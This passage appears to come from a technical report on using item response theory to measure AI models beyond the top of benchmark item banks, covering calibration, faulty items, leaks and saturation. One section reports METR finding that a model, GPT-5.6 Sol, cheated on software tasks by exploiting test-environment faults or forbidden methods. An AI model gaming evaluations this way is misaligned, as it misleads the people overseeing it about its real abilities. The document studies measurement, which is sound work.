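The most direct source is repeated attempts by the old models. A model far below an item's difficulty still has a small chance of passing it each time, provided its answers vary from one attempt to the next. The Rasch formula shows how many attempts a tester may need:

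| Logits below the item | Chance of a pass per attempt | Chance of no pass in 40 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.6% | 24 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 14% | 62 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 48% | 166 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 76% | 447 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 91% | 1,211 |

Forty attempts usually produce at least one pass from a model three logits below the item, but at four logits the chance is only slightly better than half. One pass in 40 gives an estimated distance of 3.7 logits between the model and the item, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 7.4.

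A tester can measure the distance between two sets of items much more precisely than the difficulty of a single item. Suppose 100 old models, whose abilities have the usual mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, each attempt 50 new items of difficulty 6 once. They should produce about 20 passes in 5,000 attempts. If the items are all about equally hard, the tester can use those passes to place the whole set on the old scale with a standard error of about 0.2 logits.

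This precision depends on the Rasch formula being right at pass rates of about 0.4%. If scoring errors added 20 passes, the estimated difficulty would drop by 0.7 logits. Models that share a knowledge gap could instead fail every attempt, which would make the items look harder than they are for a model of that general ability.

Partial credit can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail score hides. One version uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Takayama and Shimizu let these probabilities enter the calibration as fractional scores between 0 and 1. If Y is the score and η is the log-odds of a pass, each answer contributes

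ln(1 + e^η) − Yη

to the quantity that the program minimizes. A probability of 0.02 therefore counts as 2% of a pass, and the item no longer has an infinite difficulty just because no model selected the right option.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding models with probability scores improved item calibration more than adding the same number of models with pass-or-fail answers, partly because the design gave the probabilities less random variation. The simulations also assumed that both kinds of answer have the same expected value. Takayama and Shimizu warn that this assumption can fail in practice, because the probability of an immediate answer may differ from a reasoning model's chance of eventually answering correctly. A model with no idea of the answer may also give each of four options a probability of 0.25, which doesn't show how close it is to solving the question.

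Adding a hint to a new item can make it easy enough that old models sometimes pass it, while the new model still sometimes fails it. Results on the hinted version then connect the old models to the new one. The tester should calibrate the hinted version as a separate item, since passing it is not the same as passing the original. If the hint makes the item trivial for the new model, the hinted version is no more useful for connecting the models than the old items are.

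A larger compute budget changes the examinee instead. An old model allowed to generate ten times as much text before answering, or to make more tool calls, is in effect a different model with its own ability. It can serve as the middling model if it passes some new items and fails some old ones under the same budget. If the tester used the larger budget only for the new items, the model's ability would differ between the two sets.

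Both approaches assume that the extra help doesn't change which items are relatively hard. More computation may help a lot with a long proof and very little with an obscure fact. Proofs and facts in the same bank could then give different estimates of the distance.

### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang and colleagues built a system around repeated attempts, called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. It searches for items near a new model's own level and then calibrates them on the nine old models introduced earlier. In outline, it works as follows:

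1. The new model attempts five calibrated items spread over the range of difficulty, 40 times each. An adaptive program then chooses further items. The score is a posterior mean with a normal prior centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 3.
2. The test ends when the estimate has changed by less than 0.02 logits three times in a row, or after 50 adaptively chosen items.
3. If the running estimate is more than half a logit outside the old models' range twice in a row, the program interrupts the test and searches for new items that the new model passes about half the time.
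4. All nine old models attempt each new item 40 times. With their abilities held fixed, the program estimates the item's difficulty from their answers alone.
5. The program estimates the new model's ability again, from the old and new items together.

The program makes each instruction-following item from one of 823 writing requests and up to three constraints, such as a length limit. Sycophancy items combine 1,080 factual questions with persuasion strategies and scripted follow-up messages that press the model to change its answer.

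The search gives each item a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the new model's pass rate. The reward is 1 for an item the model passes half the time and 0 for one it always passes or always fails. The search more often uses requests and constraints that have earned high rewards, but still tries others. It tries more constraints when items are too easy and fewer when they are too hard. The model first attempts each item 14 times, and continues to 40 attempts only if the item looks promising. The search stops once it has 50 suitable items, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds without finding another suitable item.

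Calibrating 50 new items takes 18,000 attempts by the old models. But because step 4 doesn't use the new model's answers, an error in that model's first score can't affect the items' difficulties. For example, if a model that should score 6 first scores 2.90, that error won't set the new items' difficulties at 2.90.

Wang and colleagues first tried the search on the nine old models. Stronger models received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items for both sycophancy and instruction following. When they left out each model's answers to its own items, the correlation stayed at 0.97 for sycophancy and fell to 0.88 for instruction following.

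The fit for individual items was much rougher. Predicted and observed pass rates typically differed by 16 to 29 percentage points across the two categories, whereas chance alone would produce a difference of about 8 points in 40 attempts. Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest old model at following instructions, had an average predicted pass rate of 35% on items chosen because it had passed about half of its attempts. The calibration had therefore overestimated the difficulty of these items by roughly 0.6 logits relative to that model's ability.

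They then ran steps 4 and 5 for models from outside the calibration set. These are the results in the two categories:

| | Falcon-H1R-7B, instruction following | Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest old model | 0.96 | 2.18 |
| Score from the adaptive test | 1.28 | 1.78 |
| Score from the whole old bank | 1.38 | 3.13 |
| Score from the adaptive test plus new items | 1.99 | 2.35 |
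| Score from the whole old bank plus new items | 1.76 | 2.96 |
| New items kept / dropped | 49 / 3 | 50 / 0 |

Nearly all the new items had usable difficulties, so the old models' answers did provide overlap, but the new scores depend on which old items are used to calculate them. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scores 2.35 logits with one set of old items and 2.96 with another. That difference of 0.61 is far larger than the stated standard errors, which are 0.04 or less. The standard errors are calculated as if the item difficulties were exact and the Rasch model held, so they leave out the main sources of disagreement between the scores.

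Falcon-H1R-7B's score rose by 0.38 logits when the new items were added to the whole old bank. Some of the rise may be an artefact of the calibration, because the difficulties were too high for Qwen2.5-72B. Other errors may work in the opposite direction. A length limit cut off 22% of Falcon's answers to the old instruction-following items, and these passed less often than complete answers.

With only nine calibration models, an item's estimated difficulty can also depend heavily on a single model. When Wang and colleagues removed one old model at a time, the median change in an old item's difficulty was about 0.1 logits in both categories, but one change in twenty was larger than 0.5 logits. In each category, at least one item moved by more than ten logits. Switching between two standard fitting methods stretched or compressed the difficulty scale by 8 to 10%.

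When scored on all available items, both models in the table are about 0.8 logits above the strongest old model. The strongest old model should pass about 31% of attempts at items that far above it, so 40 attempts provide plenty of passes. The largest extension in the study was a little over two logits, on the scale for refusing harmful requests.

The procedure would probably fail for items six logits above the strongest old model. That model would have a 91% chance of failing all 40 attempts at such an item, so the program would have to drop most of the new items. It would underestimate the difficulty of the few it kept, because each would have been kept only after a lucky pass. If the strongest old model passed one attempt in 40 and we ignored the other old models, the item would appear to be 3.7 logits above it instead of six.

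### When the search fails to start

In ordinary use, the program searches for new items only if the adaptive estimate is far enough outside the old models' range. On the sycophancy scale, the upper threshold is 2.18 + 0.5, or 2.68. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had an adaptive score of 1.78, so the program would not have searched and would have reported 1.78, even though the model scored 3.13 on the whole bank.

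The other cases in these two categories have the same problem. Falcon-H1R-7B's adaptive score is 1.28 on instruction following, below the threshold of 1.46, and 2.40 on sycophancy, below the threshold of 2.68. All three results are outside the old models' range on the whole bank, but none of the adaptive scores is high enough to start the search. Wang and colleagues could produce new items for two of the three cases because they selected the cases using whole-bank scores, which an ordinary adaptive test would not have.

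The prior probably didn't cause the low score of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, because a prior with a standard deviation of 3 has little influence after several hundred attempts. More likely, the model did worse relative to item difficulty on the few items the program selected than on the rest of the bank. Repeating each item 40 times gives an accurate pass rate for that item, but it doesn't make a small selection of items more representative. The repetition also helps the estimate settle quickly, because each additional item soon makes up only a small part of the data.

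Wang and colleagues suggest that a later version of the rule use the posterior probability that the model is outside the range. This probably would not have helped here, because several hundred attempts would have produced a narrow posterior centred near 1.78. A safer rule would give every new model some of the hardest calibrated items, whatever its running estimate. On items with b = 3, a model at 1.78 should pass 23% of its attempts and a model at 3.13 should pass 53%, so even a few such items could show that the adaptive score was too low.

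## Faulty items and unearned passes at the top of a bank

The hardest items in a bank can separate strong models only if they are scored correctly. A faulty item may have a wrong answer key, a test that rejects correct solutions, or wording that leaves out something the grader requires. A weak model loses little from such an item because it would probably have failed it anyway. But a model that can solve every sound item fails only the faulty ones, so its score depends on how many of them it is given.

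### One wrong key among forty items

Suppose a model far above the bank takes forty Rasch items with b = 2, one of which has a wrong answer key. The model answers all forty correctly, but its record shows 39 passes. The single failure makes the maximum-likelihood estimate finite:

θ = 2 + ln(39/1) = 5.66

The stated standard error is about 1.0. With two wrong keys, the score is 2 + ln(38/2), or 4.94, with a standard error of about 0.7. Neither record looks suspicious, because the Rasch formula predicts one failure in forty for a model at 5.66 and two for a model at 4.94. The next table gives the score that corresponds to a model's average number of passes.

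| True ability | Score with one wrong key | Score with two wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| 6 | 5.11 | 4.63 |
| 8 | 5.57 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 5.65 | 4.94 |

One item with a wrong answer key lowers the score of the model at θ = 2 by only 0.05 logits, but it lowers the score of the model at θ = 10 by more than four. The models at θ = 8 and θ = 10 then get nearly the same score, which looks like a plateau in ability.

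A longer test makes this false ceiling look more certain. With 400 items and ten wrong keys, the strongest models still score 5.66, but the stated error falls to 0.32. Higher item discrimination lowers the ceiling. If the original forty items have a discrimination of 2 and one has a wrong key, the strongest models score 3.83 with a stated error of 0.5.

Warm's correction doesn't help much, since it gives 5.27 with the faulty item and 6.37 without it. If the tester finds and drops the faulty item, the model has passed all 39 remaining items. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then infinite again, and the tester can report only with 95% confidence that the model's ability is above 4.53, which is less definite than 5.66 ± 1.0 but correct.

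### Why faulty items collect at the top

Calibration models fail faulty items too, so calibration tends to record these items as hard. There is some indirect evidence of this in *BenchMarker* (2026), which uses a language model to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions. Questions with at least two writing flaws had a higher estimated difficulty than the others in all four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. (A writing flaw doesn't necessarily make the answer key wrong, and some badly written questions may also be harder for legitimate reasons.)

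Suppose a bank of 1,000 Rasch items contains 20 faulty ones, and calibration places them all among the hardest 100. Faulty items then make up 2% of the bank but 20% of its hardest 100 items. A strong model that takes forty of those 100 will get about eight faulty ones. If all forty have b = 2, and the model fails the eight faulty items and passes the other 32, its ability estimate is 2 + ln(32/8), or 3.39, however able it is.

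Two-parameter calibration offers some protection against faulty items. It tends to give them low discrimination, so they provide little information about models near their level and the program rarely selects them. For models far above the bank, however, items with low discrimination provide more information than items with high discrimination, as described earlier. The program may therefore start selecting faulty items when it tests the strongest models.

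### A ceiling below one

In 1981, M. A. Barton and Frederic Lord added an upper limit, d, to the item response formula to allow for accidental mistakes by able people:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is the four-parameter model. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls d the item's *feasibility*, the highest chance even a very able model can have of passing it. METR's curve with a 99.5% cap uses the same idea to allow for lapses on short tasks.

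With d = 0.975 and no guessing, a model whose ability is far above the items' difficulty still fails one item in 40 on average. A record of 39 passes is therefore no evidence against a very high ability, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is infinite. The 95% lower bound on ability is 4.31.

The tester can't learn d from this record. A ceiling of 1 with an ability of 5.66 and a ceiling of 0.975 with unlimited ability both predict a 97.5% pass rate, so they fit the 39 passes equally well. Estimating d requires calibration models far enough above an item that ordinary difficulty can't explain their failures, and the hardest items usually have no such models.

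Even a known ceiling costs information. With a = 1 and c = 0, the formula that Zhou and colleagues use reduces to

information = dσ(1 − σ)² / (1 − dσ)

where σ is the Rasch chance of a pass.

| Ability minus difficulty | Information, d = 1 | Information, d = 0.975 | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.238 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0073 | 41% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 9% |

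A ceiling of 0.975 barely reduces the information an item gives about a model at the item's level, but it removes more than half of the information about a model four logits higher. Beyond that, each logit cuts the information to about a seventh of its previous value, compared with a little over a third without the ceiling.

Zhou and colleagues fitted this model to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The strongest language models had estimated abilities well above 3, while few items had a difficulty above 1. When ability is that far above difficulty, a small error in d can change the ability estimate a great deal. Twelve passes or failures per item are also little evidence for estimating each item's four parameters.

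A shared ceiling also allows for a small chance of a fault in every one of the forty items, which reduces the information from each. If the tester can find and remove the faulty item, the other 39 keep all their information, so finding faulty items is better than allowing for them in the formula.

### Finding faulty items from the answers

Results on a faulty item usually agree less well with results on the rest of the test, and statistical searches look for this disagreement. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) calls an item bad if it systematically breaks the test's measurement logic, for instance by depending on a formatting quirk instead of the intended skill. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) calculate the range in which several statistics should fall for a sound item and send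 items outside it to experts. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were problematic.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the four-parameter model. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items are ordinary multiple-choice questions, and others ask which of several responses to a request is best. The method has three steps:

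1. Estimate the models' abilities from items whose results broadly agree with the overall ranking, so that faulty items have little effect on the scale.
2. Hold those abilities fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0.
3. Subtract the average log-likelihood of the d = 1 fit from that of the d = 0 fit.

When d = 0, the curve falls from the guessing floor toward zero as ability rises. A positive difference therefore means stronger models agree with the answer key less often than weaker ones do.

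Of the 200 items with the largest differences, 95% had wrong keys. The difference was positive for 874 items, and 81% of these were wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. A much simpler method ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, and 91.5% of its top 200 items had wrong keys. Most of the evidence thus comes from strong models disagreeing with the key, and the fitted curves improve the results modestly.

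These precision figures are less certain than they look, because GPT-5.4, one of the 114 models, judged which keys were wrong. Removing its answers from the fit left the ranking of items almost unchanged, but GPT-5.4 may share mistakes with the other strong models. Land and Bikel also hand-reviewed the items with the clearest differences, except the expert-written science questions of GPQA Diamond, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a key when the choice was subjective.

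The method also needs many models. Precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. A bank calibrated on nine models, like that of Wang and colleagues, would be near the low end of this range.

### Hard or broken

If every model fails an item, the answers alone can't show whether it is hard or broken. They set no upper limit on its difficulty, and a broken item that no model can pass, even by guessing, would explain the failures just as well as a very hard one.

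Land and Bikel inspected 27 items that none of the generative models had passed. Their notes classify 22 as having wrong keys, five as subjective, and none as simply hard. But most of these items offered only two options. If about a hundred models had just been guessing, many would have been right, so the universal failure suggests that something drew them to the other option. On an open-ended mathematics problem, a guess is almost never right, so every model would fail a problem that was sound but very hard.

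The method can also flag sound items. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions in the fit, although Land and Bikel assume the keys are correct because experts validated them. On these six, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key produces the same pattern of passes and failures.

An unsolved item is more likely to be broken when fewer sound items remain unsolved. Suppose a new set has 100 items, ten of them broken. After a model has solved 20, one in eight of the remaining items is broken. After a stronger model has solved 80, half of them are, and after 88, ten out of twelve are. An item that seemed hard when the set was new is now probably broken, even though its own record hasn't changed.

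Repeated attempts can rule out bad luck. A model at 5.66 has a 1 in 40 chance of failing a sound item with b = 2 and, if the attempts are independent, about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing it five more times in a row. Repeated failure points to something about the item, but someone has to read the item to find out what.

### What the audits found

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, in a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It then completed a human review and released a corrected set on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 42% of the problems had contained errors. The numbers of corrected and removed problems imply the following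 breakdown:

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The errors were about as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, but Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others.

Such errors had already lowered strong models' scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two faulty problems found during the evaluation of GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model. GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 should have received credit for both problems, and three other models or settings should have received it for one. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on an agency's blog, reports that the June correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly the same. If so, the old set was more reliable for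 ranking models than for measuring their absolute performance.

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a problem in open-source software and is graded by tests it can't see. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

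They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. The other 5.1% had various problems. A model that solved everything except these roughly 82 flawed tasks would score about 84%, only three percentage points above the best score at the time.

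An audit of failures alone can raise scores but never lower them, because it misses tasks that accept wrong solutions. The same bias arises if a tester reviews only the items that a favoured model failed and drops the faulty ones. The tester can avoid this bias by also reviewing a sample of the items the model passed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Of the 286 tasks that an automated filter flagged for closer study, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. These counts exclude any faults the filter missed in the other 445 tasks.

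### Passes that a model did not earn

The SWE-bench Pro figures also imply that models passed many broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105.

Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The agents put about 30 tasks in this category and the engineers about 69. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks that were broken in other ways, depending on whose count is used. It may have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or its training data may have included the solutions.

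Leaked answers affect scores much as a guessing floor does. If a model has memorized the answers to a share m of the items, its average pass rate is m + (1 − m)σ(θ − b). With ten of the forty items leaked, a model at θ = 0 scores about 1.33, one at θ = 2 scores 2.51 and one at θ = 6 scores 6.29. The weakest model gains the most, so the leak makes the models look closer in ability than they are.

Leaked keys can also reverse the order of two strong models. On the forty items with one wrong key, a model that answers everything correctly gets an ability estimate of 5.66. An equally able model that has memorized the wrong key passes all forty and gets an infinite estimate.

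OpenAI has evidence that leaks help models pass flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

Wrong keys can help reveal such leaks, because a capable model is otherwise unlikely to agree with them. Land and Bikel compared reward models, which score other models' responses for use in training. On preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys their method flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. This could mean that it trained on the benchmark data or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but a tester can't tell which from the answers. A tester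 could keep some faulty items in the bank for this check and leave them out of the score.

Comparing a model's scores on held-out problems and on the rest is another way to check for unearned passes. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the Tier 4 problems held out from OpenAI and 18% of the others, which is no sign that access helped. But the two sets may differ in difficulty, so the comparison could miss a small advantage.

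Estimated item difficulty is a less reliable sign of leaks. In *BenchMarker*, the MMLU questions flagged as contaminated were easier for models, with a difficulty of −0.420 compared with −0.055 for the others. But on two of the five benchmarks, the flagged questions were slightly harder.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also earn false passes during the test itself, by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) counts both as cheating. In June, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. The 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

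| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The standard rule keeps a model from gaining credit by cheating, but it treats every cheating attempt as if the model could not have completed the task honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids that assumption but left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. If models cheat more often on tasks they can't solve, discarding the attempts also removes mostly failures and makes the estimated horizon too long.

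The same problem arises on an ability scale. Suppose a model takes forty items with b = 2, passes 34 honestly, fails one honestly and cheats on five. Its score is 3.73 if the five count as failures, 5.53 if the tester discards them and 5.66 if they count as passes. If the model had attempted all forty honestly, it would have passed between 34 and 39 and scored between 3.73 and 5.66. None of the stated standard errors includes this uncertainty.

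METR doesn't consider any of its three horizons a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Repairing the affected tasks and running them again would be better than choosing among the three treatments, since honest attempts would supply the missing passes and failures.

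## How fast item banks lose their top end

Each new generation of models passes more of the hardest items in a bank, even if every item is sound. The bank can measure the strongest models for longer if its hardest items are further above those models' ability and if models improve more slowly.

### The useful life of a bank

We can define a bank's *useful life* as the time until the strongest model reaches the hardest items that still provide information:

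useful life = (difficulty of the hardest informative items − ability of the strongest model) / (yearly gain in the strongest model's ability)

METR's suite is a convenient example because it measures both task difficulty and model ability in human time. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured 50% horizon, at 12 hours, and no task in the suite takes a human more than 30 hours. The horizon needs log₂(30/12), or about 1.3, doublings to reach the longest tasks, which would take about five months if it doubles every four months.

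The answer depends on the doubling time. METR gives three, each for a different starting year:

| Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 12 to 30 hours |
|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 8.5 months |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 5.7 months |
| 4 months (working figure) | 5.3 months |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 3.9 months |

METR published these trends before it removed the slope penalty, so the faster rates are probably a little too fast.

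The calculation assumes that progress stays steady and the listed task lengths are correct. It also assumes there are enough tasks near 30 hours to measure anything, which is doubtful. METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR acknowledged that the enlarged suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

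The end point is also debatable. A model with a 30-hour horizon passes 30-hour tasks half the time, which is when they are most informative. With the slope of about 0.6 fitted to Opus 4.6, a model would need a horizon of about 840 hours to pass them 88% of the time. Using 88% as the end point instead of 50% would, in theory, keep the suite useful for another 19 months.

In practice, METR has to estimate the slope from the same results as the horizon. Suppose a model passes 30-hour tasks 70% of the time. Its horizon is about 163 hours if the slope is 0.5 and about 87 hours if the slope is 0.8, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to show which slope is right. It is therefore reasonable to treat the suite as having reached its limit once models reach its longest tasks.

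The suite didn't last that long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already called it "nearly saturated". In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. Going from 12 to 16 hours is only 0.4 doublings, which takes less than two months at the four-month rate.

### The speed of the frontier

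A single benchmark can't measure progress for long, because models soon reach its ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put models and whole benchmarks on a common scale. Their formula resembles the two-parameter model, with a benchmark's average score in place of the chance of passing one item:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty has a shallow slope. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place the easy and hard ones on the same scale.

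The capability of the strongest models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4.5 is at 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high setting is at 2.65. Ho and colleagues also related capability to METR's time horizons. By that conversion, 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, although their main text gives about five.

Progress may have sped up. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to change once, the best fit was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Their method found accelerations in 38% of simulated datasets that had none, so this is weak evidence by itself. METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, which makes the speedup more believable.

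Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This is close to the earlier estimate of 0.55 of Ho and colleagues' units, which is about 13 ECI points.

Multiplying this speed by a benchmark's slope gives the yearly gain in logits on that benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes for two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks).

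| | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per ECI point | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Frontier's gain per year | 2.9 logits | 1.1 logits |
| Time from 20% to 80% | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| Time from 5% to 95% | 2 years | 5.3 years |
| Extra life from doubling the number of questions | 2.8 months | 7.4 months |

The last row follows from the shape of the curve near the ceiling, where every 0.69 logits of progress halves the expected number of failures, so doubling the number of questions of the same difficulty offsets only 0.69 logits. Extending a benchmark's life this way therefore takes many new questions. Spreading the same number over a wider range of difficulty extends it further, but leaves fewer questions near any one model's level.

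These lifetimes roughly match Epoch AI's observation that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The average rate of frontier progress can still be a poor predictor of how long a particular benchmark will last, especially if developers concentrate on the skill it tests.

### Two benchmarks that went faster

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 97.6% on the 43 problems of the corrected set in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. At ARC-AGI's slope, the rise from 5% to 95% would have taken two years, but it took about 14 months. (Some of the rise came from correcting and removing faulty problems.)

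Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.5% at its release in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard testing software and, on the same day, 99.9% with other software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Whether the benchmark still leaves room for higher scores therefore depends on the testing procedure.

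In March, nobody could have worked out ARC-AGI-3's useful life from its scores. A score of 0.5% puts a model 5.3 logits below the benchmark's difficulty. At a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, that is 25 points, and the frontier would need 22 months to reach 50%. At a slope of 0.08, it would need almost five years. The frontier reached 50% in less than six months. When every model scores near zero, the scores cover only the bottom of the curve, so a benchmark slightly above the frontier with a steep slope looks the same as one far above it with a shallow slope.

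Ho and colleagues warn that their fit likely overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks somewhat, because few models do well on them. If so, a useful life calculated from that difficulty will be too long.

### The benchmarks that hold up the index

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as "saturation-proof" because it connects old benchmarks to new ones. This is fair for comparisons over time, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 can share a scale even if no single benchmark separates all the models between them. But the newest model's position still depends on benchmarks it hasn't saturated.

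The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its statistical model assumes that the noise in a benchmark score shrinks near 0% and 100%, so a benchmark loses information near its ceiling roughly as a Rasch item does. A benchmark provides about a fifth as much information when a model scores 95% as when it scores 50%, and 4% as much when it scores 99%.

Suppose a new model scores 99% on eight benchmarks and 50% on four others, all with the same slope and noise. The four unsaturated benchmarks then provide 93% of the information about its capability. If the model is ten ECI points better at one of those four than its general capability suggests, its ECI score rises by about 2.3 points, or two months of frontier progress. With all twelve benchmarks at 50%, the same ten-point advantage would raise the score by only 0.8 points.

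Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. The index compresses all skills into one number, so its value for a frontier model depends partly on which skills the remaining unsaturated benchmarks test.

*A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the loss of precision with a simple model based on one benchmark at a time. A hypothetical GPT-6 score below the ceiling gives an ECI of 161.6 with an error of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives 176 with an error of 4 points. The post assumes constant noise, which it says fits poorly near the ceiling. If the noise instead shrinks there, as Epoch AI assumes, the error at 95% is only about 2.3 times the error at 50%.

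Epoch AI's published intervals also widen toward the top. The 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 but 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model from June 2026. The wider interval corresponds to more than five months of progress. Saturation may not be the main cause, because Epoch AI treats GPT-5's value as exact, so uncertainty grows with distance from it. The intervals for old, weak models are wide too.

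Epoch AI includes a model in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would therefore get no ECI. The rule is sensible because the model's estimated capability would otherwise depend mostly on those three scores. But it means the index can continue to cover new models only as long as benchmark developers keep supplying harder tests.

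### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

The cases so far are famous, and people may have noticed them because they saturated quickly. Akhtar and colleagues studied a broader sample of 60 text benchmarks, which were between one month and almost ten years old.

Their *saturation index* compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. For a benchmark with n questions, it is

standard error of the gap = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

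R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high and values of at least 0.9 very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were at least high, and 14 of those were very high.

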